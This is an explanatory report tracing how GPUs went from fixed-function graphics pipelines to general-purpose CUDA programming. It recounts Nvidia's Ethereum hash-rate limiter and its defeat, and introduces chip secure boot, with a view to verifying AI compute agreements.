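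To support the word "sufficient", the group built a renderer that handled the entire language and compared its results with those of Pixar's commercial renderer in more than 2,000 tests. The images never matched bit for bit, but they usually looked alike. The word "necessary" has weaker support. RenderMan shaders clearly use abilities that standard OpenGL lacked, but the paper does not rule out that a long series of ordinary passes could have imitated them. The claim is best read as a practical one about what hardware would need to run such shaders fast.

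The group also tried a 16-bit floating-point format, with 1 bit for the sign, 5 for the exponent and 10 for the fraction. It was enough for most shaders but failed for some calculations of how quickly a surface changes from point to point, because these subtract nearly equal numbers. Just above 1, the format's values are about 0.001 apart, so 1.0003 and 1.0001 both round to 1 and their difference becomes 0.

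The three RenderMan images for which the paper gives figures needed 144, 280 and 500 million pixel writes, or about 550 to 1,900 times the number of pixels in each image. Peercy and colleagues gave no speeds for these images, but the ISL shader with the highest write rate wrote about 31 million pixels a second. At that rate, hardware that supported the two extensions would have taken roughly 5 seconds for the image with the fewest writes and 16 seconds for the one with the most. The real times might have been longer, because floating-point numbers take up more memory than 8-bit colours. The renderer also lacked some features outside the shading calculations, including transparency and motion blur.

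Owens and colleagues later wrote that even the fixed-function pipeline could run any RenderMan shader, given enough passes, though they noted that the demonstration used a simulation with added floating-point operations. The cards on sale in 2000 ran a useful but restricted language. Running the full language required a pipeline that was still fixed-function but had floating-point arithmetic and more flexible memory reads.

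SGI's group argued that their approach was better than building programmable processors into the hardware, as in the PixelFlow research machine. If the compiler ran on top of OpenGL, they wrote, chip designers could keep their hardware fast and simple "without compromising on capabilities". A year later, Nvidia chose programmable hardware for its vertex stage. But the two approaches were compatible. The later version of SGI's compiler could also use the GeForce cards' register combiners to fit more work into each pass.

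### Body scans and matrices

Some people used fixed-function graphics hardware for calculations that had little to do with drawing a scene, such as reconstructing images from CT scans. A CT scanner sends X-rays through a body from many angles and measures how much the body weakens each ray. The usual way to turn these measurements into a picture of the inside is filtered backprojection. The computer filters the measurements, spreads each one back along the path of its ray, and adds up the results from all the angles. Dense tissue shows up where the paths of many high measurements cross.

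Backprojection, a step in reconstructing tomographic images, spreads rows of measurements across an image at different angles and adds the results. Texture hardware can do the spreading because it stretches and rotates images, and blending can do the adding. *Tomographic image reconstruction and rendering with texture-mapping hardware* (Azevedo, Cabral and Foran, 1994) describes doing this on an SGI Reality Engine, where backprojection ran about 600 times faster than on a 100 MHz CPU. Medical scanners commonly used specially designed parallel processors for this job, but the graphics workstation could do it with its existing drawing hardware.

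Six years later, in *General calculations using graphics hardware, with application to interactive caustics*, Trendall and Stewart used graphics hardware for mathematics at an earlier stage than the final image. Their work was still for graphics, in this case caustics, the bright, moving patterns that sunlight makes on the bottom of a swimming pool. But they wrote that the hardware "can be exploited for much more general computation".

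Matrix multiplication is closer to AI workloads. In *Fast matrix multiplies using graphics hardware*, Larsen and McAllister (2001) presented a method for multiplying large matrices on low-cost graphics cards. They described it as literally visualising the steps of a simple parallel algorithm.

It is easy to see how the calculation can fit into passes. Each entry of the product C = AB is a sum,

Cᵢⱼ = Aᵢ₁B₁ⱼ + Aᵢ₂B₂ⱼ + … + AᵢₙBₙⱼ

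The hardware can compute the matrix product C = AB by treating C as an image with one pixel per entry. For the first term, it stretches column 1 of A across the image and row 1 of B down it, multiplies the two, and writes the result to the framebuffer. For the second term, it does the same with column 2 and row 2, but adds the result to what is already there. After n terms, every pixel holds its entry of C. If the first row of A is (0.1, 0.2) and the first column of B is (0.5, 0.7), the top-left pixel holds 0.05 after the first term and 0.05 + 0.14 = 0.19 after the second.

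Larsen and McAllister reported correct results and a speedup, but said that the limited precision of the hardware of the time restricted the immediate use of their method. They called it a technique for "technology on the horizon". A sum of 1,000 products, each between 0 and 1, can be as large as 1,000, but an 8-bit framebuffer cannot store a value above 1. Dividing every product by 1,000 first would keep the sum in range, but each term would then be at most 0.001. The smallest value above zero that the framebuffer can store is 1/255, or about 0.004, so every term would round to zero.

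### How much the list of operations decided

Nobody was trying to prevent any of these uses. OpenGL's settings were public, and the SGI paper that combined them came from a company that sold graphics hardware. These successes are therefore weak evidence of what people could have done if a manufacturer had wanted to stop them and could change its chips and drivers in response.

A list of permitted operations does not by itself determine which computations are possible. Addition, multiplication and table lookup are simple steps, and they became general because the application could save a result, feed it into another pass, and choose the next pass based on what it found. Peercy and colleagues wrote that their method would also suit other graphics interfaces if these had some way of sending data through the pipeline again. A chip with the same blending settings but no way to copy the framebuffer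 back could still have added colours, but it could not have saved an intermediate result for later or looked one up in a table. Working out what such a chip could do would have required studying how data moved around it as well as the list of operations.

It was also hard to tell what an individual pass was for. Drawing an object in flat grey with blending set to multiply could be a step in rendering marble or almost anything else. SGI's compiler labelled each pass with the line of the shader that had produced it, to help programmers find mistakes. Without those labels, an observer would have had to work out the purpose from the whole sequence of passes and the data.

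The computer's CPU could already perform any of these calculations, only more slowly. The operations built into the graphics chip therefore mattered mainly for speed and accuracy, and their effect varied widely between jobs. CT reconstruction sped up by a factor of 600 because it relies on stretching and adding images, which the hardware did best. Film shaders needed hundreds of times as many pixel writes as the image had pixels, and large matrix products were limited by 8-bit colour. The restricted set of operations held back a job most when the job was least like drawing. This is a difficulty for any plan to restrict AI chips to inference, because training is much like inference.

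## How did short shader programs become arbitrary code?

Between 2001 and 2007, chipmakers removed the GeForce 3's limits a few at a time, until programmers could write GPU programs in a lightly extended version of C. Most of the dates in the table come from *NVIDIA Tesla* (Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues, 2008), whose first author helped design the GeForce 3's vertex engine.

| Date | Hardware or software | Limit that disappeared |
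|---|---|---|
| 2002 | ATI Radeon 9700 | The pixel stage offered only preset operations on low-precision numbers |
| 2004 | Nvidia GeForce 6 | Pixel programs could not branch, and vertex programs could not read textures |
| 2005 | Xbox 360 | Vertices and pixels needed separate processors |
| 2006 | Nvidia GeForce 8800 | Programs had no integer arithmetic and could not write to memory addresses of their choice |
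| 2007 | CUDA | Programmers had to present every calculation as drawing |

### Ten million factorials

Before these changes, *Using Modern Graphics Architectures for General-Purpose Computing* (Thompson, Hahn and Oskin, 2002) described a C++ framework that fed lists of numbers to a GeForce4 as if they were vertices. The card's vertex programs, like the GeForce 3's, had at most 128 instructions and no branches. OpenGL could not return results directly from the vertex stage, so they continued through the pipeline and came out as pixels in an off-screen image.

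The group timed three small programs on lists of ten million numbers, against a PC with a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4:

| Calculation | GPU instructions | CPU time | GPU time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(πx³) | 13 | 1,220 ms | 190 ms | 6.4 |
| x⁵⁰ | 49 | 4,180 ms | 250 ms | 16.7 |
| Factorial of a number from 0 to 9 | 59 | 1,650 ms | 330 ms | 5.0 |

To compute the factorial of 5, an ordinary program multiplies 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 and stops. The vertex program could not stop early. It contained eight copies of the loop body and used comparison instructions to leave finished values unchanged. The GPU ran all eight copies for every number and was still five times as fast as the ordinary program.

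Thompson and colleagues also tried two more realistic problems. The GPU multiplied two 1,500 × 1,500 matrices 3.2 times as fast as the CPU. The other problem was 3-SAT, which asks whether any choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. As the list grew from 500 to 2,000 conditions, the GPU's running time barely changed, while the CPU's rose noticeably.

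These comparisons favour the GPU somewhat. The CPU versions were plain C++, without hand-written SIMD instructions for the Pentium. The GPU's answers were also less precise, because each result passed through an 8-bit pixel. On lists of only 10,000 numbers, the overhead of setting up the GPU seemed to cancel its advantage.

The paper ends with requests to chipmakers. Thompson and colleagues wanted longer programs, because twelve times as many multiplications had taken only three times as long. They also wanted faster memory transfers, more precise results, and logical operations such as AND. Their most important request was a way to carry data from one vertex to the next, which Nvidia had ruled out so that the chip could process vertices in parallel. Chipmakers met most of these requests within five years.

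### Longer programs and better numbers

Microsoft's Direct3D standards set minimum capabilities for each generation of hardware. *The Direct3D 10 System* (Blythe, 2006) lists the instruction limits for each version. The limit for vertex programs rose from 128 instructions in 2001 to 256 in 2002, at least 512 in 2004 and at least 65,536 in 2006. Pixel programs started at 12 instructions and had the same limit as vertex programs by 2004.

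Making a program longer does not by itself make its running time harder to bound. The GeForce 3's vertex engine started 200 million instructions a second, so it would have run a program of 65,536 instructions without branches in about a third of a millisecond per vertex.

In 2004 Beyond3D, a graphics hardware site, reported that the GeForce 6 hardware put no limit on the length of vertex programs, and that the remaining limit came from the programming interface. Two years later, Microsoft listed the maximum length for both vertex and pixel programs as "No restriction".

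The Radeon 9700 brought 24-bit floating-point numbers to the pixel stage, and Nvidia's GeForce FX followed with 32 bits. This removed the precision problem that had limited large matrix multiplications on fixed-function cards, without making the programs harder to read.

### When the cost depends on the data

Branching made programs harder to analyse, but only slightly at first. In the 2002 standard, a vertex program could contain a loop, but the application had to fix the number of repetitions before drawing. Suppose a lighting program runs 10 instructions, plus 8 for each lamp. If the application sets the number of lamps to 4, the program runs 10 + 8 × 4 = 42 instructions for every vertex. An inspector therefore needs the settings as well as the program, but can still calculate exactly how many instructions will run.

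With dynamic branching, the choice depends on values that the program computes as it runs. Nvidia offered this for vertices on the GeForce FX, and the 2004 standard required it for vertices and pixels alike. A program could now, for example, find the square root of a by starting with x = 1 and repeatedly replacing x with

(x + a/x) / 2

until the result was accurate to within 0.001. For a = 2 this takes 3 repetitions, and for a = 1,000,000 it takes 13. An inspector who has the program but not the data can no longer give its exact cost. If the programmer makes a mistake in the stopping condition, the loop may never end.

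Branching was slow at first. As Owens and colleagues explain, GPUs processed pixels in groups that had to execute the same instruction at the same time. If pixels in a group took different branches, the chip ran both sides and discarded the results each pixel did not need.

Programmers therefore used other parts of the chip to control their calculations. GPUs have circuits that skip pixels hidden behind nearer objects. In a simulation of flowing water, a programmer could mark the cells that contained solid rock as hidden, and the chip would skip them. GPUs could also count how many pixels an object had changed, which showed whether the object was visible. Programmers used this count to decide whether a calculation needed another pass. An observer who saw a chip running visibility tests could not safely conclude that it was drawing a scene.

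### One processor for every job

GPUs used to have separate processors for vertices and pixels, typically about three pixel processors to each vertex processor. Large triangles left the vertex processors mostly idle, and small ones left the pixel processors idle. The two kinds of processor were also becoming so similar that designing both was wasteful. The GeForce 8800, released in November 2006, had 128 identical cores that could run either kind of program. Its designers wrote in *NVIDIA Tesla* that the generality required to run both "opened the door" to a new kind of parallel computing. So Nvidia had good reasons to build a general processor even for customers who only played games.

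Unified processors handled vertices, pixels and non-graphics calculations on the same cores, so these kinds of work were no longer physically separate. This did not make an individual program harder to analyse.

The new generation also supported integers and operations on individual bits. Owens and colleagues noted that earlier GPUs had been poorly suited to cryptography because they lacked these features.

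Letting programs write anywhere in memory was a bigger change. Pixel programs could already read from any position in a texture, but each could write only to its own pixel. Suppose a researcher has the ages of a million people and wants to count how many are at each age from 0 to 99. The natural method is to go through the list once, adding 1 to the matching counter for each person. A pixel program could not do this, because the data determine which counter to change. The researcher could instead assign one pixel to each age and have its program search the whole list, but this takes 100 million reads rather than a million.

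The GeForce 8800 had instructions that could read or write at an address the program had calculated. Someone reading an earlier pixel program knew which location each run would change, but on the 8800 that could depend on the data. Programs running at the same time could also write to the same address, and the result might depend on which one wrote last. The same program with the same data could then give different answers on different runs, unless the programmer prevented it.

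### From rectangles to C

Even with suitable hardware, researchers had to describe their calculations as graphics. For example, they might want to multiply each number in a list x by a constant a, add the matching number in a list y, and store the result in y, where each list holds a million numbers. Owens and colleagues describe the usual method. The programmer stored each list as a texture of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels and wrote a pixel program that read one number from each texture, multiplied and added. To start the calculation, the programmer drew a rectangle that covered exactly 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, and the resulting image contained the new values of y.

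This took people who understood both computer graphics and the scientific problem, such as molecular dynamics, and such colleagues were hard to find. Ian Buck, who did early work in this area as a researcher at Stanford University, told The Next Platform that his group there got GPUs to multiply matrices by having them render a triangle.

The group's answer was Brook, a programming language that Buck, Foley and colleagues (2004) presented in *Brook for GPUs*. Its main additions to C were streams, lists whose elements the chip can process in parallel, and kernels, the functions it applies to them. The compiler turned streams into textures and kernels into pixel programs, so the programmer did not have to mention textures or pixel programs. The group tested five applications, including the multiply-and-add above, image segmentation and ray tracing. The Brook versions ran about as fast as hand-written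 GPU code and up to seven times as fast as the CPU versions.

Brook hid the graphics from the programmer, but the chip still ran pixel programs, with their limits. Buck joined Nvidia in 2004 and worked on a more direct approach, which became CUDA. *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (Nickolls, Buck and colleagues, 2008) uses the same multiply-and-add as its first example. Without needing a rectangle or a texture, the programmer writes a short C function for one element and tells the GPU to run it on many threads, each handling one position in the list. With 256 threads to a block, a million elements need 3,907 blocks. The last block has 192 more threads than it needs, so the function first checks that its position is inside the list.

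In 2008, a CUDA function on the GPU still could not call itself, and a kernel could not start further threads. Nickolls, Buck and colleagues said these restrictions were for efficiency, and Nvidia later lifted both. They also reported that CUDA programs ran 263 times as fast as CPU versions for one method of reconstructing MRI scans, and 50 to 250 times as fast for simulating stars under gravity. The CPU versions were serial, so using all of a CPU's cores would have narrowed the gap.

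CUDA made the source code for a matrix multiplication easier for an inspector to understand, because the calculation no longer had to be written as a drawing operation. But the source code was probably further from what the chip ran than it had been on the GeForce 3. The compiler translated it into an intermediate language, and a second program translated that into the chip's own instructions, merging some steps and deleting others.

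### What a checker can decide

Every GeForce 3 vertex program ended, so nobody needed to test whether one would. Turing's result on the halting problem shows that no test can always tell whether a program with loops and unlimited memory will stop. If such a test existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the test on its own code and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. It would loop forever if the test predicted that it would stop, and stop if the test predicted that it would loop. The prediction would be wrong either way, so no such test can exist.

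In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to questions about what programs compute. Rice's theorem says that if a question about a program's results, such as whether the program ever outputs a white pixel, has the answer "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, then no procedure can answer it correctly for all programs.

This is because we can turn any program P into a new one that runs P, ignores its output, and then outputs a white pixel. The new program outputs white only if P stops. A perfect test for white pixels would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The theorem does not cover questions about the text of a program, so counting its instructions or checking its signature is as easy as before.

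Both results assume unlimited memory, but a real GPU has a fixed amount. If a program never stops and nothing outside interferes, the machine must eventually return to an earlier state, and a checker could in principle wait for that to happen. This is impossible in practice, because even the 128 megabytes on the card that Thompson and colleagues used hold 2³⁰ bits, and the number of possible states of those bits has more than 300 million digits.

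These theorems are less of an obstacle in practice, because a checker does not have to handle every program. It can answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", and an inspector can reject any program that gets a "don't know". Many useful programs are easy to analyse. The multiply-and-add function has no loops. Ordinary multiplication of two n × n matrices has loops, but the size of the matrices determines how often they run. The total is n³ multiplications, or a billion for n = 1,000.

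Programmers can also accept a restricted language in return for guarantees. The Linux operating system lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its core. A verifier first checks that each program will end and access only permitted memory, and until 2019 it rejected all loops. It still rejects some harmless programs because it cannot prove they are safe. Nvidia's vertex programs of 2001 offered similar guarantees.

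Undecidability is probably not the main difficulty for AI workloads. Most of the arithmetic in AI models is matrix multiplication and similar operations, and an inspector can calculate how much computation they require. That amount does not show whether a kernel is helping to train a model or to answer a query, but a program's purpose was just as hard to see in 2001. The change since then is that inspectors have lost their easy guarantees about running time and memory.

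### Who wanted general-purpose chips

Nearly everyone involved wanted the limits on shader programs gone. Microsoft designed Direct3D 10 over three years with game developers and chipmakers including ATI, Nvidia and Intel. According to Blythe, developers complained that programs were allowed too few instructions and texture reads, which forced them to simplify their methods or split them into several passes. Thompson and colleagues argued that manufacturers could sell more chips if they made general computing easier. Nvidia evidently agreed, and by 2008, according to Microprocessor Report, it was redesigning and repositioning its GPUs for much more than games. Early customers for CUDA included oil and gas companies, defence organisations and research laboratories.

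No law seems to have prevented graphics chips from becoming programmable. Export rules of the period restricted sales of very fast computers to some countries, but the restrictions were based on speed, not on whether users could program a graphics chip.

Most of the remaining limits were expensive to remove. Developers often asked for a programmable version of the last stage of the pipeline, which blends new colours with old ones. Microsoft and the chipmakers considered it for Direct3D 10 but decided it would cost too much.

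Designers of display hardware had moved from special-purpose to general-purpose designs before. In *On the Design of Display Processors* (1968), T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland described a cycle they called the "wheel of reincarnation". A designer gives a display a simple processor to relieve the main computer, then adds one useful feature after another until the display processor is itself a full computer. It then seems sensible to relieve that computer with a simple processor, and the cycle starts again.

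GPUs went through about half of this cycle between 1999 and 2007. Since then, designers have moved partly back towards special hardware. Nvidia added circuits for matrix multiplication to its data-centre GPUs in 2017, and a few companies have designed chips around a single AI model. But Nvidia kept the programmable cores alongside the matrix circuits, so its customers could still run any program they had run before.

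## What happened when Nvidia tried to limit one workload on its GPUs?

In February 2021, Nvidia announced that its next gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would run one kind of program, Ethereum mining, at about half speed. The restriction became known as the hash-rate limiter. Nvidia dropped it twenty months later, after other companies' software had restored full speed on most of the affected cards.

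Ethereum is a cryptocurrency network whose members keep a shared record of payments. Until September 2022, miners competed to add the next batch of payments to the record. A miner's GPU put the batch through a hash function, a calculation whose result looks like a random number, and tried again with slightly different input until the result fell below a target. The winner earned new coins. The hash rate is the number of attempts per second, usually in millions (MH/s), and a miner could expect to earn

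income per day = (own hash rate ÷ all miners' hash rate) × total payout per day

Halving a card's hash rate therefore halved its income, while its electricity bill might stay the same. In March 2021, an RTX 3060 without the limiter made about $5 a day in profit, so it could earn back its $329 launch price in 66 days. If electricity cost 50 cents a day, the card's income was $5.50 a day. Halving that income would reduce the profit to $2.25 a day and lengthen the payback time to 146 days.

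### Separate cards for miners

Nvidia had faced the same problem in 2017, when the price of Ethereum's currency rose from under $10 to nearly $800. Nvidia's managers wanted to sell to miners and still have enough cards for gamers, according to the *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022), with which the SEC, the US securities regulator, settled a case against the company. Nvidia launched cards meant only for mining, starting with the P106-100 in June 2017, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025).

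Many miners bought gaming cards anyway. The SEC found that mining had been a significant factor in the growth of Nvidia's gaming revenue, and that the company had failed to tell investors. Nvidia paid $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. Its staff could only estimate the miners' share of sales, because the company had no way to track which gaming cards miners bought.

In 2021 Nvidia tried mining cards again, this time together with the limiter. Wuebbling's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021) announced the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP). These cards had no display outputs and did not draw graphics.

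The CMP mining cards were not especially good at mining. The table shows some of the figures from Smith and Cutress (2021), *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, published on the hardware site AnandTech. The GeForce numbers come from a mining website and the CMP numbers from Nvidia, so the comparison is rough.

| Card | Ethereum hash rate (MH/s) | Power (watts) | MH/s per watt |
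|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 3090 | 121 | 290 | 0.42 |
| GeForce RTX 3080 | 98 | 224 | 0.44 |
| GeForce RTX 3070 | 62 | 117 | 0.53 |
| CMP 90HX | 86 | 320 | 0.27 |
| CMP 50HX | 45 | 250 | 0.18 |
| CMP 30HX | 26 | 125 | 0.21 |

At half speed and the same power, an RTX 3070 would run at 31 MH/s, or 0.26 MH/s per watt, almost the same as the best of these mining cards. A limiter on GeForce cards would therefore make the mining cards look much better by comparison.

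Miners could also sell a used GeForce card to a gamer, which they could not easily do with a card that had no display outputs. Resale mattered to Nvidia too, because used cards had flooded the market and competed with its new ones after the previous mining boom ended in 2018.

### A "secure handshake"

Wuebbling's announcement described the limiter as part of the driver, which would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50%. Smith and Cutress doubted that a limit in the driver would last, because miners stood to gain so much money by removing it. Nvidia's spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo answered that the driver, the chip and its firmware performed a "secure handshake" that "prevents removal of the hash rate limiter", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia: RTX 3060 vBIOS Prevents Removal of Hash Rate Limiter* (2021). Nvidia gave few details,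 but the system used signatures to check that the driver and firmware came from Nvidia.

A fixed-function card could not ripple a tent's canvas at all, but the RTX 3060 could mine at full speed, and its owner could still write any program for it. Nvidia therefore had to detect mining as it happened and then slow the card down. The missing display outputs on the CMP cards were closer to a fixed-function limit, since no driver update can add a connector.

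The limiter also gave Nvidia no information about how its cards were being used. A year after introducing it, Nvidia still reported "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand for its GPUs.

### Recognising a miner

Ethereum mining was easy to recognise because it spent most of its time reading from unpredictable places in memory, which games and most other GPU programs do not. The driver also checked for signs that a card was installed in a mining machine.

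Billy Tallis of AnandTech still predicted that the limiter would slow some programs that weren't mining cryptocurrency. In a comment under Smith and Cutress's article, he contrasted it with Intel's lock on overclocking, which means running a processor faster than its rated speed. Hardware can measure a clock speed, but determining a program's purpose is a different kind of problem. Tallis compared Nvidia's plan to building antivirus software into a driver. A reader replied that cryptocurrencies are much harder to change than viruses, because a new mining algorithm splits the currency in two unless everyone switches.

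For Ethereum, the reader seems to have been right. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (Smith, 2021) reports that, by May 2021, AnandTech had seen only mining trigger the limiter on an RTX 3060. That was one site's experience rather than a systematic test, but a limiter that regularly halved the speed of games would have been hard to miss.

Nvidia needed a very low rate of false positives. Suppose a million people own a card and 100,000 of them mine cryptocurrency. If the limiter wrongly slows 1% of the others, 9,000 customers have a card that doesn't perform as advertised. That risk gives a company good reason to define its target narrowly, which leaves other workloads unrestricted.

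Nvidia's definition also covered some currencies with algorithms similar to Ethereum's. Ethereum Classic, a separate currency with a nearly identical algorithm, also ran slowly, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022). *Latest NVIDIA Drivers Remove LHR Limiter From GPUs* lists Autolykos, another coin's algorithm, as limited too. Other coins ran at full speed. To slow them as well, Nvidia would have had to study each algorithm and make sure its new test did not also flag a game or a physics simulation.

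AI workloads are easier to change than Ethereum mining was. A miner had to compute the same function as everyone else, or the network would reject the answer. An AI developer can change a model or its training code without anyone else's agreement.

### Nvidia's own driver removes the limit

The first version of the limiter lasted less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25, 2021. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that in March Nvidia released a test driver for developers without the complete limiter. Two other hardware sites confirmed that with this driver the card could mine at full speed, which KitGuru's *Nvidia confirms it released a beta driver* put at about 48.5 MH/s.

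Del Rizzo told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating.

Signature checks could not block this driver because its signature was valid. A signature shows who approved a piece of software, and Nvidia had approved this one by mistake. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while large mining operations mostly used Linux, and because some of the limiter's other checks still worked.

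Nvidia had to get every release right, because the people who benefited from a mistake like this had no reason to install a later fix. If each release has a 1% chance of such a mistake, the chance of at least one in 20 releases is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Nvidia responded by changing the cards it had not yet sold. From mid-May, new RTX 3060s required a more recent driver. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that Nvidia had permanently altered the new chips so they would reject older firmware, much as game consoles do.

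On May 18, Nvidia extended the limiter to the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti. These models had gone on sale without it, so Wuebbling promised in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the box would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR) label. Cards customers already owned kept their full speed. Nvidia left out the RTX 3090, which cost $1,500 and was less popular with miners because it took longer to pay for itself.

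### Full speed again

Miners got their speed back in stages. By August 2021, mining software could reach 70% of the original rate on LHR cards, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining* (2021). In December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, still said that nobody would be able to restore full performance.

Two months later, thieves broke into Nvidia's computer systems. The company noticed the breach on February 23, 2022, and confirmed that they had taken employees' login details and some proprietary information (IT Pro, *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*, 2022). A group called LAPSU$ claimed responsibility and said it had source code for the limiter. Unusually for an extortion attempt, the group demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter rather than pay a large sum of money (SecureWorld, 2022). Nvidia refused, according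 to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*.

On May 7, 2022, a mining software company called NiceHash announced that its software fully restored Ethereum mining on some LHR cards, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported the next day. NiceHash did not explain how it had done this, so it is unclear whether the stolen files played any part. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*, several outlets tested the software and found that it worked. (An earlier program that promised the same thing had turned out to be malware.)

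The exceptions were two newer cards, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had a revised limiter. Within weeks, NiceHash said it had recovered 90% of their speed too, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

Ethereum stopped using miners on September 15, 2022, in a change known as the Merge. Nvidia released driver 522.25 on October 12, and owners of LHR cards soon noticed that the limiter was gone. Nvidia had not mentioned this in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022).

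The next table gives the reported hash rates in MH/s. For the first two cards, the limited rate is half the full rate. The last column includes figures from Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* and Digital Trends' *Nvidia just changed its mind on a controversial cryptomining feature*.

| Card | Without the limiter | With the limiter | After its defeat or removal |
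|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 48.5 | About 24 | 47 (October 2022 driver) |
| RTX 3080, 10 GB | 98 | About 49 | Almost 100 (May 2022 software) |
| RTX 3080 Ti | Never on sale without it | 75 | 103 and 112 (October 2022 driver) |

PC Gamer measured the RTX 3080 Ti's limited rate by mining Ethereum Classic with an old driver and then with the new one. The limited rate was 75 MH/s, or 73% of the full rate of 103 MH/s. It may have been this high because the mining software had already recovered some of the speed.

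By then the extra speed was worth very little. PC Gamer estimated that a card drawing 300 watts would need about 600 MH/s to break even on Ethereum Classic. It thought Nvidia had simply removed code it no longer needed, while TechPowerUp suspected Nvidia was trying to clear unsold cards.

### Did miners buy different cards?

Little evidence shows whether the limiter got more cards to gamers. In August 2021, Kress told investors that LHR cards made up over 80% of shipments in the then-current GeForce generation, according to Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2021). TechSpot, in *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion*, took this to suggest that most cards had gone to gamers. But the figure only covers what Nvidia shipped, and miners could buy LHR cards too, since a card running at 70% of full speed might still be worth having.

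Sales of the mining cards (CMPs) are more informative. If the limiter pushed miners away from GeForce cards, some miners should have bought CMPs instead. The table combines Nvidia's figures, mostly from its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*, with TechSpot's figure for first-quarter CMP sales. First-quarter gaming revenue is estimated from the growth rate Nvidia reported for the second quarter.

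| Quarter | CMP revenue | Gaming revenue |
|---|---|---|
| February to April 2021 | About $150 million | About $2.8 billion |
| May to July 2021 | $266 million | $3.1 billion |
| August to October 2021 | $105 million | $3.2 billion |
| November 2021 to January 2022 | $24 million | $3.4 billion |

CMP sales rose in the quarter when Nvidia introduced the LHR cards, but they were well below the $400 million the company had expected. They then collapsed, even as nearly all new desktop GeForce cards came with the limiter. Over the whole year, CMPs brought in $550 million, about 4% as much as gaming.

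This doesn't look like a lasting move from gaming cards to mining cards. But the weak sales don't show that the limiter had no effect, because mining was also becoming less profitable, and Nvidia attributed the weak sales to that. Miners who avoided LHR cards could have bought older cards or a competitor's, or stopped expanding. Separating these effects would require knowing who bought the cards, and Nvidia said it didn't know.

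### Failure or delay?

The limiter failed to do what Nvidia claimed it would. The company said its handshake prevented removal of the limit, but removed the limit itself within weeks. Kress said nobody would restore full speed, but NiceHash did so five months later. TechPowerUp argued that the limiter had done nothing to relieve the shortage of graphics cards, and that the fall in cryptocurrency prices and the Merge had ended the shortage. The timing supports this, since card prices had been falling for months before NiceHash's announcement.

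But the limiter probably did cost miners money for a while. Consider an RTX 3080 with the limiter, bought in late May 2021. It mined at about half speed for two and a half months and at no more than 70% for the next nine. Its average over that period was at most

(2.5 × 50% + 9 × 70%) ÷ 11.5 ≈ 66%

so its owner lost at least a third of the Ethereum the card could otherwise have mined. Most of the mining boom's remaining profits came in those months. A delay of a year can be valuable to a company that wants to influence who buys its cards during a shortage.

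Nvidia also risked little, because it could sell every card it made and so lost few sales by driving some miners away. It only had to make GeForce cards less attractive to miners than the alternatives. Smith and Cutress predicted in February 2021 that the limiter might not last long and that miners would keep buying cards as long as mining was profitable.

The limiter's opponents were miners and software companies who wanted to earn more from cards they owned. Nvidia never presented it as protection against a government, which might have far more money and expertise and might care little about the cost. The limiter's defeat shows that people with a commercial motive can overcome this kind of restriction, but it is less informative about a system designed from the start to resist states. The limiter's partial success is also weak evidence that such a system would work, because slowing most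 miners for a year was useful to Nvidia, while a single large violation could defeat the purpose of an arms control agreement.

After Ethereum mining ended, two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, turned their GPUs to AI and scientific computing, according to *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023). *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) revives the idea of selectively slowing a chip, this time for AI. GPU mining has also returned. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) estimates that about 320,000 GPUs were mining a newer coin called Pearl, whose protocol is supposed to make the mining computation useful for other purposes.

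## How could anyone check what code an accelerator ran?

Nvidia's limiter could slow a miner's card, but it left no record of which cards had mined. An inspector checking an AI agreement would need a record to establish whether the work the operator declared happened as described and whether the chips did anything else. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. One layer is security features inside the chip, two more are network taps and physical sensors outside it, and the other three depend on people.

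### What a chip can prove about its software

Secure boot relies on digital signatures. Whoever holds a private key can sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, sets out the steps:

1. The manufacturer creates a pair of keys and puts the public key in the chip's read-only memory.
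2. The manufacturer signs each version of the firmware with the private key.
3. When the chip starts, it uses the public key to check the firmware's signature.
4. If the signature is missing or wrong, the firmware does not load.

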